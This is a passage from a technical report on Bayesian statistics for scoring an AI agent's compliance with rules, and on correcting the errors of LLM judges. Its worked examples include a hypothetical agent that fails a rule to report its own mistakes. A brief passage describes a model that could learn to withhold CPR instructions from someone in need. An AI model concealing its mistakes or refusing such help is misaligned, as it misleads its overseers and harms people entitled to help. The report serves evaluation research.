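The posterior means also rank the rules differently from the raw rates, because some rules were tested more than others. The rule against denying being an AI falls from first by raw rate (100%) to third by posterior mean, while identity checks rise from fourth (94%) to first. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under a uniform prior, the posterior mean ranks language models in the same order as average accuracy when every model has the same number of trials on the same questions. The prior then shifts all the scores in the same way, so the Bayesian calculation adds a measure of uncertainty without changing the ranking.

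### Which intervals contain the true rate as often as they should

Bowyer and colleagues compared five kinds of interval by simulation. They drew 100 true rates at random between 0% and 100%. For each rate they generated 200 sets of pass/fail results at each of four sizes, *N* = 3, 10, 30 and 100, for a total of 80,000 sets. They then computed intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5% and measured each kind's *coverage*, the share of its intervals that contained the true rate. They repeated the simulation five times with new random numbers, and the coverage figures barely changed.

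Four of the five were the normal, Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and uniform-prior Bayesian intervals. The fifth was the *bootstrap*, which draws thousands of new samples from the observed verdicts, with repeats allowed, and uses the spread of their averages to set the interval. The bootstrap shares a weakness with the normal interval. If the agent passed all twelve tests, every new sample also consists of twelve passes, so the interval has zero width.

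The normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate less often than they should have. Even with 100 tests, nominal 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. With three tests, coverage falls to about 50% if all true rates are equally likely (own arithmetic), because half of all records are then all passes or all violations, and the interval for such a record has zero width. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to the intended coverage at all four sample sizes, while the Clopper–Pearson intervals were too wide.

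This comparison favours the Bayesian interval because the simulation drew its true rates from a uniform distribution, which is also the prior that the Bayesian method assumes. The interval therefore has the right average coverage by construction. Among simulated agents that passed 19 of 20 tests, for example, the true rates follow exactly the distribution that the method calculates, so 95% of them must fall in the 95% interval. The main simulation can show that the normal interval is bad, but it can't show that the Bayesian one is good when the prior is wrong.

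Bowyer and colleagues addressed this with further simulations, which kept the uniform prior but drew the true rates from distributions concentrated around 50%, 83% and 17%. The mismatch made the Bayesian intervals too wide for small samples, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the number of tests grew. They also fixed the true rate at 50%, 80% or 95%, simulated 3,000 data sets for each, and got much the same results. Across these runs, the Bayesian interval's coverage was generally no worse than the normal interval's and often better.

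This answers most of the objection, since an interval that is too wide is usually a safer mistake than one that is too narrow. But the highest rate they fixed was 95%, and a company may require 99% for a serious rule. Exact binomial probabilities give the coverage of nominal 95% intervals after 20 tests (own arithmetic):

| True compliance rate | Normal | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
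|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 92% | 96% | 98% | 96% |
| 95% | 64% | 92% | 98% | 92% |
| 99% | 18% | 98% | 98% | 82% |

When the true rate is 99%, the Bayesian interval contains it only 82% of the time. An agent this reliable still fails one of its 20 tests fairly often, and the interval then stops at 98.8%. All the interval's misses at 99% are too low, so they make the agent look slightly worse than it is. The normal interval's misses are more dangerous because nearly all of them, at both 95% and 99%, come from perfect records, for which the interval is the single value 100%.

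An evaluator who only needs a lower limit on the compliance rate can avoid the problem by using a one-sided range. For 12 passes in 12 tests, the posterior puts 95% of its probability between 79.4% and 100% (own arithmetic). The two-sided credible interval stops at 99.8%, so it excludes an agent that never breaks the rule.

All of these calculations assume independent tests. Where several tests share a scenario, Bowyer and colleagues use a model in which each scenario has its own pass rate, drawn from a Beta distribution around the overall rate θ:

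scenario rate ~ Beta(*d*θ, *d*(1 − θ))

When *d* is small, some scenarios are reliably easy and others reliably hard, and they become more alike in difficulty as *d* grows. Two runs of one scenario have a correlation of 1/(1 + *d*), so the 0.5 assumed earlier for the approval tests corresponds to *d* = 1 (own arithmetic). To fit the model, they draw 10,000 pairs of θ and *d* from their priors and weight each pair by how well it predicts the results. Of the methods they tried on grouped tests, only this one had the right coverage across sample sizes, whereas clustered standard errors gave coverage that was too low in small samples.

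A rougher fix is to scale the counts down to the effective sample size. If the 20 approval tests count as only 6.7 independent tests, as in the earlier repeated-prompt example, the posterior is roughly Beta(7.3, 1.3), with a mean of 85% instead of 91% (own arithmetic).

### How much the choice of prior matters

Evaluators who have no particular information sometimes use the *Jeffreys prior* instead of the uniform prior. It comes from the statistician Harold Jeffreys's rule for choosing priors, which gives consistent results whether someone works with rates or a transformed version of them, such as odds. For pass/fail tests, the rule gives Beta(0.5, 0.5). This prior counts as one test, compared with two for the uniform prior, and puts more weight near 0% and 100%. Before any tests, it gives a rate above 90% a probability of 20%, compared with 10% under the uniform prior (own arithmetic).

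When the agent complies in all 12 tests of a rule, the Jeffreys prior gives a mean of 12.5/13, or 96%, against 93% with the uniform prior. The lower end of the 95% interval rises from 75% to about 81%, and the probability that the agent complies more than 95% of the time rises from 49% to 74%. On the 200 identity checks, the same change of prior moves the mean by only 0.2 percentage points (own arithmetic). So for a rule with twelve tests, two priors that are both meant to add almost no information can lead to opposite release decisions. An evaluator who publishes a score for such a rule should state the prior and, if possible, the result under another one.

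Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-Agent*, work out when the uniform-prior mean is more accurate than the raw rate. They measure accuracy by the average squared error over repeated samples. For *n* tests and a true rate θ, the errors are

raw rate: θ(1 − θ) / *n*

posterior mean: (*n*θ(1 − θ) + (1 − 2θ)²) / (*n* + 2)²

Adding two imaginary tests makes the estimate vary less from sample to sample but pulls it towards 50%. With a single test, the posterior mean has a smaller error than the observed pass rate for true rates between about 9% and 91%. As the number of tests grows, that range narrows to between 15% and 85%.

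Most of the rates that matter in compliance testing lie above it. After three tests of an agent with a true rate of 95%, the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 13 percentage points for the raw rate and 20 for the posterior mean. If the true rate is 70%, the raw rate has the larger error, at 26 points compared with 18 for the posterior mean (own arithmetic). The uniform prior gives even odds that an agent breaks a rule more than half the time, which is much too pessimistic for most rules and most current agents. The main reason to use it on sparse records is that it provides intervals, which the raw rate doesn't.

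An evaluator could choose a more realistic prior, such as one based on the agent's results on similar rules. Bowyer and colleagues say such priors can narrow the intervals, but warn that the choice can be arbitrary and introduce bias. This risk is greatest for rules with the fewest tests. A company that chose Beta(19, 1) could report a posterior mean of 95% compliance with its rule on threats of self-harm without running any tests.

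### Three ways to read a posterior

A posterior is a whole distribution, and a company usually needs a single number from it. The mean, a low quantile and the probability of exceeding a required level lead to different conclusions about the example agent. These figures use the uniform prior (own arithmetic):

| Rule | Mean | 5% quantile | Probability that the rate exceeds 90% | Probability that the rate exceeds 95% |
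|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | 93.6% | 90.5% | 97% | 21% |
| Keep system prompt confidential | 93.5% | 87.8% | 87% | 36% |
| Ask for approval | 90.9% | 79.3% | 64% | 28% |
| Never deny being an AI | 92.9% | 79.4% | 75% | 49% |
| Report its own mistakes | 60% | 25% | 5% | 1% |
| Pass on threats of self-harm | 50% | 5% | 10% | 5% |

The *mean* is the probability that the agent passes its next test, given the prior and the record. A company can use it to forecast the number of violations. But it doesn't show how much evidence there is. Identity checks and the AI rule have means within a point of each other, although one has 200 tests and the other 12.

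The *5% quantile* is the level that the true rate exceeds with 95% probability. It accounts for how few tests a rule has had, so the AI rule falls eleven points behind identity checks. A company that releases agents based on this figure will have to test each rule enough times, because a rule with only a few tests can't score high even if the agent passes them all. But a low figure can mean either that the agent often breaks the rule or that the rule has had few tests, and readers need the counts to tell which.

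The *probability of exceeding a required level* is the most direct answer to the release question. If a company requires 90% compliance, it can be 97% sure that the agent meets this level on identity checks and 64% sure that it does on asking for approval. The company still has to decide how sure it needs to be. Requiring 95% certainty that the rate exceeds 90% is the same as requiring a 5% quantile above 90%, and only identity checks meet that requirement.

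The ranking on this measure depends heavily on the required level. Identity checks come first at 90% but fourth at 95%, where the AI rule leads with 49%. After 200 tests, the agent's rate on identity checks is probably near 94%, which is below the 95% requirement. The AI rule has had only twelve tests, so a rate of 97% or 99% is much more plausible for it. At 90%, even the untested rule scores higher than the rule on reporting mistakes, because a uniform prior puts 10% of its probability above that level, and one violation in three tests cuts this to 5%. A company that ranks its rules this way could conclude that it should worry least about the ones it has hardly tested. It is safer to conclude that compliance has not been shown whenever the probability is well below the required certainty, however the rule ranks against the others.

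The same approach can express uncertainty about how one model compares with others. In *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability that a new model falls in each position among six known OpenAI models, instead of giving it a single accuracy score. With 20 questions, the most likely position for each of several test models still had a probability of at least 65%. With 10 or fewer, that probability fell below 50% for DeepSeek-R1, and neighbouring positions became hard to tell apart.

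### A quantile that decides which rules take effect

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) uses a posterior quantile to make decisions automatically. VEPA is a guardrail, a program that allows or refuses an agent's actions before they happen. It learns filters from experience, such as one that blocks sending confidential data outside the company. A language model proposes the filters, and a conventional program checks that they don't contradict one another. A filter that passes this check can still be wrong about future cases, so VEPA also requires evidence before the filter takes effect.

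The evidence comes from past actions that people have labelled as safe or unsafe. VEPA counts the cases that support a filter's decision and those that contradict it. Here the unknown rate is the filter's error rate, and with a uniform prior its posterior is

Beta(1 + contradicting cases, 1 + supporting cases)

The filter takes effect only if a chosen quantile of this distribution is at or below 5%. Nguyen and colleagues use the median by default. A filter then needs 13 supporting cases if it has no contradictions, about 32 if it has one, and about 51 if it has two. VEPA checks again as new labels arrive, so a later contradiction can switch a filter off.

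If a company applied this standard to the example agent, treating violations as errors, the rule against denying being an AI would fall one test short. With 12 passes in 12 tests, the median estimate of its violation rate is 5.2%, and one more pass would lower it to 4.8%. None of the other rules would qualify either. Even the rule on identity checks, with 12 violations in 200 tests, has an estimated rate above 5% (own arithmetic).

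The median is a lenient choice, because a filter with 13 supporting cases still has a 49% chance of an error rate above 5% when it takes effect. Requiring the mean to be at most 5% would take 18 supporting cases, because the small chance of a much higher error rate pulls the mean above the median. Requiring the 95% quantile to be at most 5% would take 58 (own arithmetic). Nguyen and colleagues chose the median so that the system could learn from few labels, and they acknowledge that it isn't a conservative bound. Their formula lets a company set a stricter quantile for filters that allow actions than for those that refuse them, which makes sense if wrongly allowing an action does more harm.

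In one experiment they switched off the evidence requirement, so that every filter took effect as soon as it passed the consistency check. This lowered the guardrail's final F1 score by 0.03, while removing the consistency check instead lowered it by 0.13. The score runs from 0 to 1 and here gives equal weight to allowing and refusing correctly. So in this system the evidence requirement helped, but much less than making sure that the filters didn't contradict one another.

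VEPA's counts also overstate the evidence for a filter, because the language model writes filters in response to past cases and VEPA then counts some of those cases as support. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using only cases that arrive after a filter is created, or setting some older ones aside, although filters would then take longer to qualify. Compliance testers face the same problem when they rewrite an agent's instructions after a failed test and then rerun that test. A pass shows that they fixed that case, but it is much weaker evidence about the other situations in the mix, and adding it to the Beta posterior as an ordinary pass would inflate the score.

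### Raw rates against posteriors in an agent's controller

Wu and colleagues tested whether replacing a posterior with raw success rates affects how well an agent works. Their system, Bayesian-Agent, maintains a library of skills, which are written procedures that an agent can reuse. After each task, a controller uses a skill's record to choose whether to gather more evidence, correct a recurring fault, split the skill into narrower ones, shorten it or retire it. A raw rate could mislead the controller early on, because a skill that fails on its first task has a success rate of 0%.

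They ran the controller both ways on 40 financial reasoning tasks, starting from an empty record each time. They used two DeepSeek models and two programs for running the agent, their own and an existing one called GenericAgent. These are the numbers of tasks solved:

| Program | Model | With posterior | With raw rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | V4 Flash | 28 | 15 |
| Their own | V4 Pro | 28 | 18 |
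| GenericAgent | V4 Flash | 21 | 21 |
| GenericAgent | V4 Pro | 26 | 23 |

In their own program, the posterior version did far better than the raw-rate version but used more than twice as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). It used 10.9 million against 4.0 million with Flash, and 9.9 million against 4.2 million with Pro. The raw-rate version solved more tasks per token, but Wu and colleagues caution against reading this as efficiency, because its runs often stopped before producing a valid answer.

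With GenericAgent, there was no difference for Flash and a small one for Pro. If each task counts as an independent test and both versions start from a uniform prior, Pro's result of 26 against 23 gives only about a 75% probability, by this report's arithmetic, that the posterior version is better. The same calculation gives about 99% or more for the two comparisons in the paper's own program. These probabilities are too high because the controller changes the skills as it goes, and an early decision can affect many later tasks.

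The experiment also can't show how much of the gain came from adding a prior to the success rate and how much from using additional information. The posterior that guided the controller combined each skill's successes and failures with other features of its record, including the kind of failure, the number of steps and the cost. The raw-rate version replaced that posterior with successes divided by attempts. The system also stored a Beta mean, but mainly as a summary for people checking its decisions.

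## Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The intervals so far treat every verdict as correct, so they describe how often the judge reports a violation, which can differ from how often the agent commits one. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* makes this point about judges that can give different verdicts on the same run. With such a judge, the estimated rate describes the whole evaluation pipeline, including the judge. Running more tests doesn't remove this difference, because it only makes the estimate of the judge's reporting rate more precise.

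Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The *detection rate* is the share of violations that the judge flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of compliant runs that it flags. Suppose an agent violates a rule in 2% of runs, and the judge has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 1,000 runs, the judge will flag about 16 of the 20 violations and 49 of the 980 compliant runs. It will therefore flag 65 runs, or 6.5%, and about three quarters of those flags will be false (own arithmetic). The company would report 93.5% compliance for an agent that complies 98% of the time.

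False alarms outnumber misses here because compliant runs are much more common than violations. If the agent broke the rule in 20% of runs, this judge's misses and false alarms would cancel out. If it broke the rule in half of them, the judge would flag only 42.5% of runs, and the agent would look more compliant than it is (own arithmetic).

### The standard correction

Let *v* be the true violation rate, *D* the detection rate and *F* the false-alarm rate. Violations make up a share *v* of the runs, and the judge flags a share *D* of those. Compliant runs make up 1 − *v*, and the judge flags a share *F* of those. So

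flagged rate = *vD* + (1 − *v*)*F* = *F* + *v*(*D* − *F*)

Solving for *v* gives

true violation rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%) = 2%. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in this form for failure rates and assumes that the judge does better than guessing, so that *D* is larger than *F*. If *D* and *F* were equal, the judge would flag violations and compliant runs equally often, and its flags would carry no information.

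Suppose this judge had produced the example agent's record. The correction would change the scores as follows (own arithmetic):

| Rule | Flags | Raw compliance | Corrected compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | 12 in 200 | 94% | 98.7% |
| Keep system prompt confidential | 3 in 60 | 95% | 100% |
| Ask for approval | 1 in 20 | 95% | 100% |
| Never deny being an AI | 0 in 12 | 100% | 106.7% |
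| Report its own mistakes | 1 in 3 | 67% | 62% |

If the judge had the same detection rate but no false alarms, the 94% for identity checks would be corrected to 92.5% instead of 98.7% (own arithmetic). A company that requires 95% would then reject the agent instead of approving it, based on the same 200 verdicts.

The formula gives an impossible compliance rate, such as 106.7%, whenever the judge flags fewer runs than its false-alarm rate predicts. With no flags in 20 tests, the violation rate comes out as (0 − 5%) / 75%, or −6.7%, because the formula subtracts the one false alarm that 20 compliant runs would produce on average. This result is not unusual, since an agent that never breaks the rule would get no flags in 20 tests 36% of the time (own arithmetic). Evaluators could replace negative violation rates with zero, but they would then be reporting perfect compliance from only 20 tests.

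### Putting distributions on all three rates

In the Bayesian version, the evaluator puts a prior on the violation rate, the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, and considers only possible values of each. The evaluator then updates all three together, using the judge's verdicts on the tests and a smaller set of runs that both the judge and a person have assessed. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write out the probability of both kinds of data for any three rates and look for the rates that make the data most probable. A Bayesian evaluator instead multiplies that probability by the priors and adds up the results over all plausible error rates of the judge.

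These are the results for no flags in 20 tests, with uniform priors (own arithmetic):

| What the evaluator knows about the judge | Mean violation rate | 95% probability that the rate is below |
|---|---|---|
| It makes no errors | 4.5% | 13% |
| Detection rate is exactly 80%, false-alarm rate exactly 5% | 5.8% | 17% |
| It caught 8 of 10 known violations and flagged 5 of 100 compliant runs | 6.7% | 20% |

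Using this judge instead of a perfect one lowers the compliance rate an evaluator can claim from at least 87% to at least 80%. Most of the uncertainty still comes from having only 20 tests, but for a rule with 200 tests, the judge becomes the larger source.

### How many runs people need to check

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about the judge. For *n* tests with a flagged rate *r*, and human checks of *m*₁ compliant runs and *m*₂ violations, the variance of the corrected violation rate is approximately

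[ *r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + (1 − *v*)²*F*(1 − *F*)/*m*₁ + *v*²*D*(1 − *D*)/*m*₂ ] / (*D* − *F*)²

The terms in the numerator come from the limited number of tests, uncertainty in the false-alarm rate and uncertainty in the detection rate. In the paper's simulations with 1,000 tests and 200 human-labelled examples, 95% intervals based on this formula contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals based on the judge's raw verdicts almost never contained it, except at a few values of the true rate.

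When violations are rare, an error in the false-alarm rate matters far more than an error in the detection rate. In the 2% example, overestimating the false-alarm rate by one point lowers the corrected violation rate by 1.3 points, while the same mistake about the detection rate lowers it by less than 0.03 points. With 50 human-checked compliant runs, uncertainty about the false-alarm rate alone makes the violation rate uncertain by about ±8 points. Reducing this to ±4 points takes about 200 checked runs and reducing it to ±2 takes about 800 (own arithmetic), which few companies will check for each of two hundred rules.

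A corrected judge can give a less precise estimate than people reading the same number of runs themselves. Suppose the company has 200 judged runs of identity checks, and people have checked 50 compliant runs and 10 violations to calibrate the judge. In the 2% example, the corrected rate has a standard error of 4.7 points. If the same people had instead read 60 randomly chosen runs without using the judge, the standard error would have been 1.8 points (own arithmetic). Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge gives a better estimate than human reading with the same number of human labels. By their condition, even unlimited verdicts from the example judge would give a better estimate only if the violation rate were between about 12% and 67% (own arithmetic). None of the seven judge models they assessed on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses,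 met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark, AlpacaEval.

For most of the example agent's rules, a person can read the transcripts instead of relying on a judge. The rules on approval, denying being an AI and reporting mistakes have 35 tests between them, and reading all 35 transcripts takes less time than calibrating a judge.

When there are too many runs to read, it matters which ones testers check. A random sample shows the false-alarm rate but gives little information about the detection rate, because 50 random runs at a 2% violation rate contain no violation 36% of the time. Reading only the flagged runs finds violations efficiently but can't reveal the ones the judge missed. In the 1,000 runs above, the four missed violations are among the 935 unflagged runs (own arithmetic). Testers can estimate the detection rate by giving the judge transcripts they know contain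 violations, including some written for the purpose, though a judge may find staged violations easier to spot than real ones.

Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot of about ten compliant runs and ten violations, then dividing the remaining checks between the two according to the judge's error rates and how often it flags a run. For the example judge, their rule means checking about seven compliant runs for each violation (own arithmetic). In one of their cases, the judge caught 70% of wrong answers and rejected 10% of right ones, and about 200 labels, split evenly between right and wrong answers, were enough for an interval ten percentage points wide.

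### Sharing the judge's error rates between rules

Estimating the judge's error rates once and using them for every rule saves labels, but it works only if the judge is equally reliable on all the rules, which seems unlikely. Checking whether a refund came before its approval only requires reading a log, while deciding whether an agent has fully admitted a mistake takes interpretation. Suppose the pooled false-alarm rate is 5% but the judge flags 8% of compliant runs on one rule. A true violation rate of 2% on that rule would then be estimated as 5.9% (own arithmetic).

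Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that correcting with shared error rates can make an estimate worse. The study shares error rates between models rather than rules, but the algebra is the same. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions, where Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. Two judges graded the answers, and both were much worse at grading Gemma's than Qwen's. The raw verdicts put Gemma 12 to 13 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 22 or 33 points behind, depending on the judge. The 95% intervals excluded zero, so a reader would have been confident in the wrong winner. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful.

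The damage depends on the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, which statisticians call Youden's *J*. Since the correction divides by *J*, a mismatch in the error rates distorts the result more when *J* is small. For the example judge *J* is 0.75. In the biology comparison it was only 0.09 or 0.18 for Gemma's answers, against 0.38 or 0.53 for Qwen's. Fiedler recommends estimating *J* for each model before sharing a correction between them, but warns that sharing can be unsafe even when the values are similar. On mathematics questions, two models were practically tied and their estimates of *J* were compatible with no difference, but the shared correction still reported a clear gap between them.

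Estimating the rules together is a compromise between one set of error rates and two hundred, since partial pooling lets each rule differ from the average as far as its own data support. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposes this for judges that score responses from 1 to 5. For each rubric (the written criteria for a score), a line converts the judge's score into an estimate of the human one:

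corrected score = α + β × judge's score

Here α corrects for a judge that is generally too harsh or too lenient. If β is near zero, the judge's scores are almost unrelated to quality, and Morandi advises fixing the judge's prompt instead of correcting the scores. Five human-scored examples, or anchors, barely constrain β, so Morandi calls a rubric with only five "unidentifiable" on its own.

That claim rests on an argument, not an experiment, and it is a little too strong for scores. With the noise in Morandi's data, five anchors would typically give a 95% range for β of about 0.15 to 1.6 (own arithmetic), which is very wide but still excludes some values. The claim fits pass/fail verdicts better. If the agent breaks a rule 2% of the time, five random runs will contain no violation 90% of the time, and then they provide no information about the detection rate.

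Morandi's experiment compared the line with a neural network that can also learn curved relationships. It used GPT-4's scores in place of human ones and an artificial judge that was 0.71 points too harsh on average. With either 100 or 1,500 anchors, both methods brought the average on 200 held-out responses to within 0.08 points of the reference, so an evaluator who only wants an average gains little from the network. On individual responses, the line's typical error stayed at about 0.36 points as anchors were added, while the network's fell from 0.34 to 0.32. The experiment used a single rubric, so it didn't test whether pooling makes the correction work for a rubric with five anchors.

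Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have a more general framework, which estimates the judge's habits and the quality of the models in one analysis. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, treat each score as the sum of separate effects on a hidden scale, such as who graded the response, which model wrote it and which question it answered. For compliance verdicts, a version of their model could be

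log-odds of a flag = overall level + grader effect + rule effect + effect of this grader on this rule

The last term shows whether a judge is unusually strict or lenient on a particular rule. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* uses Bayesian methods because they can express uncertainty when data are noisy or limited.

Dubois and colleagues demonstrate the framework on simulated data about a fictional researcher who compares her own grades for 100 responses with an automated grader's. The automated grader turns out to be harsher. In a later example with several graders, a standard measure of agreement is below zero, low enough to suggest that the grades are useless, but it rises substantially after the analysis removes each grader's general harshness or leniency. The graders had mostly ranked the responses alike and differed in strictness, which is much easier to correct than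 random disagreement. Because the data are simulated, these examples show what the method can detect but not how real judges behave.

A grader's average strictness also isn't enough to correct pass/fail verdicts, because evaluators need its detection and false-alarm rates separately. When the agent violates a rule 20% of the time, the example judge flags exactly 20% of runs, so it looks as strict as a perfect human grader. But it misses a fifth of the violations, and a fifth of its flags are false (own arithmetic).

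### Which correction to use

Researchers agree that raw verdicts are biased and that intervals should include the uncertainty about the judge, but they disagree about the standard correction. Chen and colleagues prefer *prediction-powered inference*, which measures the difference between the judge's flagged rate and the human one on the checked runs, then subtracts it from the judge's rate on the rest. If people find 2 violations in 100 runs and the judge flags 7 of the same 100, the judge overcounts by 5 percentage points, so a flagged rate of 6.5% on the other runs becomes 1.5%. The method never divides by *J*, so a weak judge doesn't inflate the errors. A refined version, PPI++, also gives the judge less weight when its verdicts predict the human ones poorly.

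Chen and colleagues tested the methods on 414 to 494 human votes for each of three pairs of models, using a random tenth of the votes to calibrate the judge. The 90% intervals from PPI++ were 27 to 30 points wide, compared with 76 to 96 for the standard correction. But the 40 to 50 human votes used for calibration would have given an interval about 25 points wide on their own (own arithmetic), so these judges seem to have added nothing. The gain would also be small in the 2% example, where 100 human checks combined with unlimited judge verdicts would be worth about 122 human checks alone (own arithmetic).

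Lee and colleagues defend the standard correction because it still works when violations are more common in the checked runs than in the tests, as they are whenever testers stage violations to learn the detection rate. Suppose half the checked runs are violations. The example judge flags 42.5% of the checked runs, so it appears to undercount by 7.5 points, and basic prediction-powered inference would raise a flagged rate of 6.5% in the tests to 14%. The standard correction gives the right answer, 2% (own arithmetic).

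The choice therefore depends mostly on where the human checks come from. PPI++ is better when people check a random sample of the runs being evaluated. The standard correction is safer when they check a separate collection of examples, if the judge makes the same errors on those examples as on the runs. Fiedler's results favour PPI++ with separate human labels for each model, but even the PPI++ intervals mostly missed the true difference in biology. When the judge is that poor, Fiedler advises evaluators to weaken their claims instead of searching for a method that gives a better-looking answer. Whichever correction they use, evaluators should publish the judge's error rates with intervals, how many runs people checked and how they chose them.

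### Errors that people and judges share

All these methods move the judge's verdicts towards those of the people who check them, so they can't remove an error that both make. For example, the judges that failed the CPR answers Ahmed and colleagues describe were applying a statement that asks for generic advice "without detailing what the advice should be used for".

Human checkers who read the same statement just as literally would have agreed with every one of those flags. The measured false-alarm rate would have been zero, and the correction would not have changed the scores. Averaging several judges, as Ahmed and colleagues also did, doesn't help when all the judges apply the same statement. Checkers who went by the rule's purpose would have marked the flags as false alarms, and the corrected score would have risen, but they would have been measuring compliance with a different rule from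 the one in the document.

An evaluator who finds a problem like this should have the statement rewritten and rejudge the old transcripts under the new wording. Developers increasingly use such statements to train models as well as to score them, and a model trained on this one could learn to withhold CPR instructions from someone who needs them.

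## Using results on other rules when a rule has few tests

On a long list of rules, some scores will be very high or very low by luck alone. If an agent complies with each of 200 rules 95% of the time, and testers run 20 independent tests of each, about 72 rules will show a perfect record and about 3 will show 80% or less (own arithmetic). Developers who ranked the rules by raw compliance rate would try to repair those three, although the agent follows all 200 equally well. If their repair had no effect and they ran the tests again, the three scores would probably rise to around 95%, and the repair would seem to have worked.

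With three tests per rule, about 27 of the 200 rules would show 2 passes in 3 (own arithmetic), which is the example agent's record on reporting its own mistakes. The agent's results on other rules help show whether that record is bad luck or a real fault. If it follows nearly all its other rules at least 90% of the time, bad luck is more plausible. *Partial pooling* uses those results by estimating compliance with many rules together, which moves the estimate for a rule with few tests towards the average of similar rules.

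### Taking a prior from the other rules

The simplest version replaces the uniform prior with one that reflects results on other rules. Suppose those results suggest Beta(9, 1), which has a mean of 90% and counts as ten tests, nine of them passes. Adding the passes and violations as before gives these results (own arithmetic):

| Rule | Record | Mean, uniform prior | Mean, Beta(9, 1) | Probability that the rate exceeds 90%, uniform prior | The same, Beta(9, 1) |
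|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verify identity | 188 in 200 | 93.6% | 93.8% | 97% | 98% |
| Keep system prompt confidential | 57 in 60 | 93.5% | 94.3% | 87% | 92% |
| Ask for approval | 19 in 20 | 90.9% | 93.3% | 64% | 80% |
| Never deny being an AI | 12 in 12 | 92.9% | 95.5% | 75% | 89% |
| Report its own mistakes | 2 in 3 | 60% | 85% | 5% | 34% |
| Pass on threats of self-harm | no tests | 50% | 90% | 10% | 61% |

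The new prior hardly changes the score for identity checks, but it raises the score for reporting mistakes by 25 points, to 85%. Results on other rules account for 10/13 of the weight in that score, and what the agent did after making a mistake accounts for only 3/13.

### Letting the data choose the prior

Someone still has to decide that the prior should have a mean of 90% and count as ten tests. *Empirical Bayes* estimates both numbers from the records of all the rules. Raw rates differ between rules because the true rates differ and because of luck, and the binomial distribution predicts how much luck contributes. If every rule has *n* tests, the average rate is *μ* and the true rates have variance *τ*², then

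variance of the raw rates = *μ*(1 − *μ*)/*n* + *τ*²(1 − 1/*n*)

An evaluator can measure the left side, solve for *τ*² and convert it into the number of tests that the prior is worth:

*a* + *b* = *μ*(1 − *μ*)/*τ*² − 1

If 200 rules have 20 tests each and an average pass rate of 95%, chance alone would give the raw rates a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. If the observed standard deviation is 7 points, the true rates have a standard deviation of about 5.2 points, and the prior counts as about 17 tests. The estimate for a rule that passed 16 of 20 tests then rises from 80% to 87%, and the estimate for a rule with a perfect record falls from 100% to 98%. If the observed standard deviation were also 4.9 points, the method would estimate no true differences between rules and score every rule at 95% (own arithmetic).

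When the rules have different numbers of tests, the evaluator looks for the *a* and *b* that make the whole set of records most probable. For the example agent's five tested rules, the best fit has no differences between rules, so every rule gets 94.2%, including reporting mistakes and threats of self-harm (own arithmetic). The five records are compatible with a single rate, since an agent that complies 94.2% of the time would fail at least one of three tests about 16% of the time. But they're also compatible with large differences, because of the two rules that might differ most, one has three tests and the other has none. Empirical Bayes estimates the spread between rules and then treats that estimate as known, which is reasonable with 200 rules but too risky with five.

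### A model with layers

A full *hierarchical model* keeps the uncertainty about the average and the spread. For rule *j*, one version is

passes in *n*ⱼ tests ~ Binomial(*n*ⱼ, *p*ⱼ)

log(*p*ⱼ / (1 − *p*ⱼ)) = *θ*ⱼ

*θ*ⱼ ~ Normal(*μ*, *σ*)

*μ* and *σ* ~ priors chosen by the evaluator

The first line describes chance variation in one rule's test results. The second converts the compliance rate to *log-odds*, a scale without limits, so that the model can add and subtract effects without producing a rate above 100%. In the third line, the rules' log-odds follow a bell curve with centre *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and this shared curve lets one rule's results affect the estimates for other rules. The last line lets the evaluator consider many possible values of *μ* and *σ* and weight each pair by how well it fits the records.

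With few rules, the assumed spread can matter more than the verdicts. These are the example agent's scores with the centre fixed at its overall pass rate of 94.2% (own arithmetic):

| Spread *σ* | Report its own mistakes, mean | Pass on threats of self-harm, mean | Pass on threats of self-harm, 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% | 94% | 93–95% |
| 1 | 87% | 92% | 70–99% |
| 2 | 77% | 85% | 24–99.9% |

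With the smallest spread, the model's estimate of the agent's compliance on threats of self-harm has a margin of error of about a point either way, although nobody has tested the agent on that rule.

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) offer *HiBayES*, a framework and software for fitting such models to AI evaluations. They built it at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The fitted models can include further layers, such as questions grouped into subjects and subjects into broader domains. In its summary, the institute presents *HiBayES* as a way to get reliable results from smaller datasets.

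In the first of three demonstrations, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated Claude's accuracy at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, and its estimate of overall performance was midway between the two. A plain average over all the answers would be about 78% (own arithmetic), because most of the questions tested reasoning. The second demonstration compared Claude with GPT-4o on four benchmarks, and the hierarchical model gave much the same differences as conventional tests.

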